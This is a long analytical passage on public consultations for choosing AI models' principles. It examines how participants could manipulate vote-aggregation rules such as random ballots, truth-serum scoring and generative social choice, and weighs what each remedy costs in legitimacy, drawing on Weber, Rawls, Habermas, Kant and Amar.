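Recruitment is the main protection against people who enter several times. Anthropic's 2023 process and OpenAI's study both selected their participants, so an attacker would have needed many accounts that passed the recruiters' checks. Polis can also run as an open consultation, where anyone with a link can vote and extra accounts are easy to create.

An attacker needs few extra accounts. In the 2023 process, the average participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, so fifty fake accounts voting at that rate would cast about seven votes on each statement. If all seven were "disagree" votes in the second group of the earlier example, the statement's score would fall from 0.77 to 0.70, below the cut-off. An attacker who could choose which statements to vote on would need only five accounts.

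Automated answers often come from real people who want to save time. OpenAI's participants had to write explanations, and many paid workers already use chatbots for that kind of task. If participants do the same, a developer who asks the public to correct its model may get another model's answers instead. People have less reason to automate voting, which takes only a click, but someone running fake accounts would automate the votes too.

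### How much anyone stood to gain

In the 2023 process, a single participant's vote could have roughly an 8% chance of deciding whether a statement got in. That is the chance if she thought the statement's score was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.65 and 0.80, since switching her vote would change the score by about 0.012. In the earlier example of an evenly split vote among 1,000 people, the chance was 2.5%. It is higher here because only about 139 people voted on each statement.

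The developer's discretion reduces the incentive to lie. If a participant values the principle at $100 and the result is binding, a lie is worth about $8 to her. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer will use the principle, the lie is worth 40 cents. She would also need to know how the score works, and the principle would be only one of about 95 ideas in the constitution.

OpenAI's participants had even less to gain. They didn't know what the Spec said about the answers they were shown, and OpenAI reviewed their views internally and was less likely to change the most fundamental rules. OpenAI also revises the Spec for its own reasons. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises it around five core values.

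The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that these procedures are safe, because participants have had little to gain from manipulating them so far. That may change. OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback such as collective alignment, and its alignment researchers write that deciding which values AI systems should ultimately have requires "societal deliberation and collective input". If a public vote decided how a widely used chatbot discussed elections or abortion, campaigns that already spend heavily on persuading voters would have good reason to recruit and coach participants and to create fake ones.

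### Adding the remedies to a binding version

If Anthropic repeated the 2023 process and promised to train Claude on the result, the easiest improvement would be to change how it combines the votes, for example by accepting any statement that at least 85% of all voters agree with. This rule is independent and monotonic, so voters couldn't manipulate it in the sense defined in the first section. But it would give up the 2023 rule's protection for small groups. If 95% of an 800-person group and 45% of a 200-person group agree with a statement, it gets in with 85% overall support, although most of the smaller group didn't agree with it. Under the 2023 rule, it would have scored 0.43 and failed.

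The organiser could keep that protection by fixing the cut-off in advance and using groups that don't depend on how people vote, such as regions. A vote on one statement would then not affect the result for any other. Regions may not match the divisions of opinion, though. Age or race might match them better, but using them would require personal data. Huang and colleagues decided against analysing opinions by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

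Random dictatorship, which adopts the ballot of one participant drawn at random, needs complete ballots. The average participant in 2023 voted on only about one statement in seven, so the organiser would need a second round in which everyone judged every statement on a shortlist. Participants would also have to say what should happen when principles conflict. For example, one of the organisers' sample statements said that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be offensive, and another said that it should not say racist or sexist things. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle such conflicts. If the ballots were complete and covered these conflicts, a single draw would choose a whole constitution, and nobody would gain by lying in the second round. However, tactical votes could still affect the shortlist, and one person's views would decide the whole constitution.

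After each vote, participants could predict what percentage of people would agree with the statement, and the organiser could score both answers with the Bayesian truth serum. The organiser would have to hide the running totals, because the score gives no incentive to people who already know the result. The score would also discourage people from casting false votes on unimportant statements to get into the smaller group, because each false vote would lower their expected score.

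One difficulty is that participants may already know what most people think, since the shares who agreed and disagreed with the median statement were 75 percentage points apart. Another is that the method assumes people start from the same beliefs, which is doubtful when their votes divide them into distinct opinion groups.

Scoring could also be expensive. The organiser would have to pay about $20 per vote on average to outweigh a gain of $8 per vote, even with the cheapest payments in the earlier lock-picking example. The total for 38,252 votes would be about $765,000, and this would still not deter a bloc whose members could compensate each other.

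Participants in 2023 voted on each other's statements but didn't talk to each other, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views. It would fit best between the proposals and the vote, in small groups assigned at random. These groups could work on conflicts such as the one about offensive speech, and people could then vote in secret. The organiser would need each person's ranking of the same few options before and after the discussion to find out whether it had brought their disagreements closer to a single dimension. Several hours of discussion would also make fake accounts more expensive to run, at least if people met on video. But members of a campaign could spread misleading claims in many groups at once.

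### Letting a model draft the statements

A draw or a score protects votes but doesn't prevent loaded proposals. Having a language model write the statements is one way to avoid them. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, participants describe their opinions in their own words and a model drafts a short list of statements to represent them all. If there are n participants and k statements, each statement should represent n/k people. The procedure looks for the statement that some group of that size would support most strongly, assigns it to that group, and repeats the process with everyone else. In a test on how chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that a list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

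The theoretical guarantee of representation is, roughly, that no group large enough to deserve its own statement would be left with statements it likes much less than one it could have had. It assumes that people describe their opinions honestly and that the model predicts their support correctly.

People can gain by hiding opinions that are popular anyway. Suppose four participants are to get two statements, and the model predicts this much support for three drafts:

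| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: Protect users' privacy | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Q: Admit uncertainty | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| R: Keep answers short | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Each statement should represent two people, so the procedure ranks the drafts by their second-highest level of support. P comes first with 9 and represents Ann and Ben. R is then the best draft for Cal and Dee. If Ann doesn't mention privacy, P still comes first, with Cal's 8, but now it represents Ben and Cal. The next statement has to suit Ann and Dee, so the procedure picks Q. Ann gets both statements she wants, P and Q, by leaving out something she believes.

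To do this deliberately, she would have to guess what the others will write and how the model will interpret it, which few people could do alone. A campaign could do this more easily by telling supporters which popular opinions to leave out. If the developer let people use the drafting model in advance, anyone could test different descriptions of their views and submit the one that worked best.

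## What each remedy costs in legitimacy

Suppose everyone votes honestly and the organiser draws one ballot at random. If a user later asks why the model won't discuss climbing without ropes, the true answer is that the drawn ballot called for that rule. This explains where the rule came from but gives the user no reason to think it is a good one. The other remedies also weaken legitimacy. Few people can follow the formula behind a score, and discussion favours people who have free time and speak well in groups.

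### Deserving acceptance and getting it

People may reject a procedure that deserves acceptance, or accept one that doesn't. The sociologist Max Weber studied whether people accept authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) says that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people who live under it believe in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The philosopher John Rawls was concerned with whether authority deserves acceptance, and asked what could justify a state's coercive power. The political theorist David Beetham takes a position between the two, holding that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it.

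*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning public acceptance, and argues that an AI system's good behaviour won't secure it. Social media gave far more people a way to publish, yet the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech. The same could happen to a chatbot that gives excellent answers. A company could also win acceptance for a badly designed vote by advertising it well.

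### Standards for judging a procedure

Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that laws become legitimate through democratic justification, which suggests that everyone should have an equal say in a consultation. Jürgen Habermas also requires that decisions be supported by reasons. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) applies his view to AI, arguing that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. Immanuel Kant required that the principles behind public actions be fit to be made public. A consultation that met this standard would have rules participants could understand and check.

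Accountability matters because people in power make mistakes. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, Zakaras observes that governments are at least minimally responsive because voters can remove their leaders, although one vote gives only crude control over thousands of decisions. Abiri adds that people need a credible way to have decisions reconsidered, with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

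Others judge an authority's legitimacy by its results. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. On this view, a panel of experts could have a better claim than a public vote to choose an AI system's principles.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine two replies that also appeal to results: people may know better than experts what is good for them, and large groups may be more accurate. The second reply depends on voters judging fairly independently, doing better than chance, and facing a question with a correct answer. Even then, the experts could take a majority vote among themselves. So the argument from accuracy supports public input on some questions about AI, but it isn't enough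 on its own to justify that input.

### The case for deciding by lot

Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed using random dictatorship to elect a legislator in each district.

The main argument for letting a randomly drawn ballot decide an election is that it gives minorities a chance to win. Under majority rule, 49% of a district may never elect anyone, because the other 51% can win every election. Amar denies that a local majority is entitled to win all the time. In a draw, every ballot has the same chance of deciding the result, however the neighbours vote. Politicians also can't change a party's expected number of seats by redrawing equal-sized districts.

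Chance evens out across a legislature. If a party has 5% support in each of 100 districts, it can expect five seats, and the probability that it gets fewer than two is under 4%.

But Amar rejects the method for choosing a governor, because an eccentric governor could paralyse a state, while one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little damage. He also rejects it for votes on individual bills, because the losers could submit the same bill again the next day. A ban on resubmission would be hard to enforce, since someone would have to decide how much a proposal must change to count as new, and circumstances sometimes call for another vote.

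Both objections apply to drawing a whole AI constitution. A single draw gives one person's views as much reach as a governor's, and a developer who disliked the result might find a reason to draw again. If 30% of the ballots suit the developer, the chance of drawing one of them rises from 30% with one draw to 83% with up to five. The organiser could prevent repeat draws by holding the draw in public and fixing how long the result will stand, but a fixed term also makes mistakes slower to correct.

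Amar also worried that people would vote for themselves, hoping to win office, and suggested drawing only from candidates with more than about 1% of the vote. This threshold brings back tactical voting, because someone whose favourite has 0.5% would do better to support a more popular candidate. The same would happen if an organiser required a minimum number of similar ballots to keep extremists out of a constitutional draw.

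### Whose reasons?

A draw supplies reasons, but only one person's. The winner's ballot covers the premises as well as the conclusion, so the official record would show why the model should or shouldn't answer. But if the draw picked Panelist 2 from the original panel of three, the record would include the claim that the model can't inform adults accurately, which the other two panelists deny.

How much this matters depends on what a group decision is for. Dietrich and List contrast the deliberative ideal, in which a group decides on its reasons together, with a "minimal liberal" view, in which it decides only what to do and members keep their reasons private. Someone who holds the minimal liberal view can ignore the premises on the winning ballot and treat the draw purely as a fair way to choose an action, but a supporter of the deliberative ideal will find it hard to accept a lottery at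 all.

The draw is weaker on accountability. A legislator chosen by lot must still seek re-election, and Amar argues that such a legislator would try to please more voters because every extra vote would improve her chances. The person whose ballot is drawn has no office to lose, so if the model behaves badly, only those who ran the draw and trained the model on its result can be held responsible.

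### One draw or many

An AI developer can spread the lottery over many answers, as earlier sections described, which a state choosing a governor cannot do. Amar (1995) says in *Lottery Voting* that random ballots may give odd results in one district but should produce a more representative set of legislators overall. Many separate draws would make a model's answers more representative in the same way.

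The comparison with a legislature fails in one important way, because Amar's legislators decide by majority vote after the draw and can outvote an eccentric member. When the lottery picks a model's answer, no vote follows that could overrule it. Suppose 2% of participants think a model should give anyone instructions for making a poison. With one draw, there is a 2% chance that this becomes the rule. With a draw for each answer, about 20 of every 1,000 people who ask will get the instructions. The developer would have to exclude such questions from the lottery beforehand.

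Frequent draws also treat like cases differently. Two people might ask the same question about medication on the same day, and one might get an answer while the other gets a refusal, with no difference between them to justify it. This is hardly a problem for questions of taste, such as how formal a model should be, but it matters a good deal when the answer affects someone's health or legal position.

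### Scores that few people can check

Under Kant's test of publicity, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that in Kant's own examples, a plan fails the test if announcing it would defeat it. The published Bayesian truth serum formula passes this version of the test because, when its assumptions hold, honesty remains an equilibrium among people who understand the formula perfectly.

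The way researchers have used the formula is harder to defend. Most told participants that they would do better by answering honestly but didn't explain why, and for some people, such as the city residents in the earlier example, that promise can be false. If those people answer honestly only because they trust the promise, a full explanation would remove their reason to do so.

Hiding the running totals is more defensible. The encyclopedia gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that doesn't make it unjust, and the police can still publicly defend the general policy of unannounced raids. Likewise, an organiser could announce that the totals will stay hidden until voting closes, then publish them with the formula and the anonymous answers so that anyone can recalculate the scores.

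Some philosophers would allow more secrecy. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to advocate openly, partly because most people would misapply complicated rules. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for requiring moral theories to be public fail. *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the requirement, under which moral rules must be suitable to teach, acknowledge publicly and use to justify one's behaviour to others.

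Even if the critics are right about moral theories, a public consultation differs because it invites people to share in making a rule, and it can't honestly do that while misleading them about how it works. Sidgwick also warned that if people generally came to see lying as legitimate, their feeling against it would fade. Similarly, participants who discovered that an organiser had misled them about their payments might feel less bound to be honest next time.

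### Paying some opinions more than others

Paying people by score can still give everyone an equal say, but people then earn different amounts for different opinions. In the lock-picking example, under the peer truth serum, someone whose honest answer is yes expects to earn 1.60, while someone whose honest answer is no expects 1.07, though neither has worked harder. A participant could reasonably object to earning a third less because of her moral views.

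The organiser could fix this case by adding 0.53 to the payment for every "no". Both groups would then expect 1.60 for answering honestly, and lying still wouldn't earn more, since someone in the "yes" group would expect only 1.33 from saying no. But to calculate the bonus, the organiser has to know what each group believes about the other, and these methods are meant to work without that knowledge. A simpler option is to keep the payments small, but then they don't deter people with a large stake in the decision from lying.

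Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which charge people for their effect on others, create a more serious inequality because money changes the decision itself. In the earlier example, Cara valued a refusal at $70, and the others valued an answer at $90 in total. If Cara had twice the income and were therefore willing to pay twice as much, she would win by $140 to $90 without caring any more about the question. This may be tolerable when hospitals share a model and their valuations reflect costs to patients, but it is a poor way to decide what a model should tell everyone about abortion.

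Giving everybody an equal budget of points would remove the effect of wealth. But people would spend points that had no other use, so the charges would no longer discourage exaggeration. To discourage it, the points would also need to buy influence over other questions, and even then people who cared about only one question would have little reason to hold back.

### Who can afford to discuss

Discussion comes closest to what Habermas asks for, because people hear reasons and can answer them, but it takes time. The Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes per question, so twenty principles would take five hours, and a deliberative poll takes a weekend. Organisers can help people who are short of time by paying them and providing childcare. These measures do less for people who struggle to put an opinion into words, or who give way when a confident speaker disagrees.

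A written record can protect people who lose the argument. Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Underdetermined provisions are ones the constitution deliberately leaves open, for example because the law differs between countries. A contested provision includes the main text and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supported each and why. The same body drafts every version so that the minority ones aren't worse written.

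A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, reflects the views of an identifiable part of the public, and concerns values rather than facts. On the panel of three, disagreement about whether adults may decide for themselves about legal risks could qualify, but disagreement about whether the model is accurate could not, because evidence could settle it.

Recording dissent gives later participants a ready-made alternative and lets outsiders see whether the same part of the public keeps losing. It also gives organised groups a reason to present their members as more united and less open to persuasion than they are. Beltoft and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever asks for contested status, which should limit this but won't stop a well-prepared campaign.

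They also simulated their whole procedure and found that the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the seats on the deliberating body went to people acting in good faith. The result depends heavily on that condition, but if an organiser filled 20 seats by lot from such a population, people acting in good faith would get at least 15 of them only about 2% of the time. Somebody would have to screen the members, and the public would need a reason to trust the screeners.

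### Whether people would accept the result

The psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, as Abiri reports it, suggests that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities explain them clearly and show neutrality and respect, and when those affected have had a voice. A lottery is plainly neutral, but it does not help people understand why the result has the content it does. An opaque score gives people little idea of how it was calculated. Discussion gives people a voice if they actually get to speak.

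Juries show that institutions can accept chance in choosing people. American officials once often handpicked jurors for their supposed wisdom and moderation, which kept many women, poor people and non-white people off juries. By 1977, according to Amar, 33 states and the District of Columbia used random selection to draw up their jury lists. But jurors reach a verdict by hearing evidence and arguing, and they usually have to agree unanimously. The acceptance of juries is therefore encouraging for citizens' panels chosen by lot, but it is very little evidence that people would accept drawing an AI system's principles by lot.

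The experiments on lotteries, scores and discussion in earlier sections measured honesty, accuracy or agreement, but not whether the losers would accept the outcome. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by showing people a rule they dislike and randomly telling each person that it would come from a majority vote, a random ballot or a discussion. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a ten-point difference in acceptance. The developer should also ask participants again after they have used a model that follows the rule, since people may tolerate a lottery in the abstract but resent it once they have lost.

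### People who never took part

About 1,000 Americans took part in Anthropic's 2023 consultation, while Claude has users in dozens of countries. Even if participants have an equal say, users who weren't consulted have none. What developers owe those users depends partly on whether the users can switch to another AI system.

Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that won't buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, the refusal restricts her freedom, and the people who chose the assistant's principles need a justification. A public vote might provide one, or a market with many differently aligned models might make it unnecessary by removing the coercion.

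This makes legitimacy more urgent for some uses than for others. An adult who dislikes a chatbot's tone can often switch to another, but an applicant can't switch when the housing office has bought a single system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that, for some uses, the best approach may combine expert judgment with limited public input and safeguards against AI monopolies.

Beltoft and colleagues also point out that the rules of any democratic procedure already contain value judgments, for example about who may vote and what counts as fair discussion. A vote can't justify its own rules, and a vote on those rules would need further rules. Beltoft and colleagues accept that somebody has to begin without full authority, and ask the designers to be open about who they are, what mandate they have and whom they answer to.

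### The developer's veto

Developers currently have the final say. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that Anthropic's 2026 constitution is admirably transparent, but that publishing it doesn't make the company accountable to the people the document governs. The document doesn't mention the public constitution of 2023. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that major developers have explored democratic control of alignment without meaningfully adopting it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says that, with few exceptions, current methods allow neither meaningful public participation nor public accountability.

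Transparency is still worth having. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of anonymous labelers. It is also acceptable for a company to consult people without promising to obey them, as long as it doesn't present the consultation as control. Beltoft and colleagues use policy scholar Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of participation, which runs from staged participation through consultation to real control, and ask organisers to state which rung a procedure occupies.

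A veto can also undo the remedies for dishonesty, depending on when the developer uses it. If the developer rules out unacceptable options before a random ballot, participants still have no reason to lie, but if it can reject the result afterwards, they may. Suppose a participant values her ideal constitution at 1, a milder one at 0.8 and the developer's default at 0. If she thinks the developer would accept the milder one but reject her ideal half the time and use the default instead, submitting her ideal is worth only 0.5 to her, so she should submit the milder one.

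Appeals also discourage honest judgments if the losers can overturn a draw by complaining about its content, because participants will then submit whatever they expect to survive the complaints. An organiser can reduce this conflict between honesty and the right to contest a decision by letting reviewers correct errors in how she ran the draw or how the model applies the rules, while leaving changes to the rules for the next scheduled round.

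### Who sets the weights

A random dictatorship can give some participants a larger chance of being picked than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They add that ordinary RLHF already has weights, which the developer sets implicitly by choosing who labels. Stating the weights openly at least lets people object to them.

Even equal weighting, the obvious choice, requires deciding which people to count. Suppose a model has 50 million users in each of two countries, one with 300 million inhabitants and the other with a billion. Weighting all users equally gives each country half the influence, while weighting all inhabitants equally gives the larger country 77%. Counting only users is more natural for a personal assistant, and counting all inhabitants is more natural for a model that also affects non-users, for instance by screening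 their job applications.

The developer has a commercial interest in the weights, so a public body or an independent panel would be a better judge of them. Whoever sets the weights should publish them before anyone reports. This doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because Wojtowicz and colleagues show that honesty is a participant's best choice under any weights that don't depend on the reports.

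They also describe a way to protect people with a lot to lose. The designer sets a minimum level of welfare, such as what each person would get from a model that chose at random, and gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. On the Community Alignment data, protecting a small number of people accounted for most of the loss to everyone else. But the minimum rewards people for overstating how badly a model would treat them, so protecting minorities this way undermines the guarantee of honesty.

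### Is strategic voting wrong?

All these losses of legitimacy are easier to justify if strategic voting does harm. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that supporters of democracy shouldn't worry about it. In the 2000 American presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore because Nader couldn't win and they wanted Gore to beat George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees compare them to people who buy beer because they can't afford champagne. They call this sincere manipulation, because the voters support the option they are trying to get.

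A voting rule provably allows only sincere manipulation, or none, if it is top-monotonic, meaning that the winning option still wins when people move it to the top of their rankings. The rule that chooses the option that the most people rank first has this property.

Premise-based voting also has this property if each consistent judgment set counts as an option, because people who switch to the winning set can only enlarge the majorities behind it. Panelist 3's manipulation on the original panel can therefore count as sincere. If she votes to accept a and reject b and c, the group adopts that set, which is the best result available to her. Yet she misstates her view of both premises, since her honest answers were to reject a and accept b.

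Strategic voting is much easier to defend when people are asked what they want than when they are asked what they know. Someone who votes for Gore claims only to be backing him. Someone who says whether a model is accurate is giving testimony, and a developer who believes a strategic answer may fix the wrong problem.

The defence also doesn't cover how labelers could exploit a reward model. In the colour example, people who liked blue best and green least helped blue win by claiming to prefer green to red. They already ranked blue first, so they could gain only by overrating green. Dowding and van Hees would count this as insincere.

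Dowding and van Hees also answer five objections to strategic voting from Mark Satterthwaite, one of the two people who proved the theorem on strategyproof elections. He argues that it favours skilled voters, wastes effort, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret, and makes results less predictable. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is unequal information. They argue that voters who need to understand the rule and one another's views have a reason to learn about both, which is good for democracy. They also point out that people can deceive each other even under a strategyproof rule, for example by persuading a rival's supporters that their candidate will win without their votes.

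That reply suits national elections, where parties and newspapers explain the tactics and voters get another chance in a few years. Participants in an AI consultation usually take part once and may never see the formula, while an organised group can study it and coach its members. Suppose 900 people answer honestly on a scale of caution, with an average of 40, and 100 members of a campaign all want 70. The overall average is 43 if the campaigners answer honestly and 46 if they all report 100. Exaggerating doubles their effect on the average, so participants don't have an equal say even though each submitted one number.

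An organiser who wanted to keep the average could remove the unfair advantage by telling all participants how to exploit it: those who want more caution than they expect the others to choose should write 100, and those who want less should write 0. Most organisers would probably switch to the median rather than print that advice on the form.
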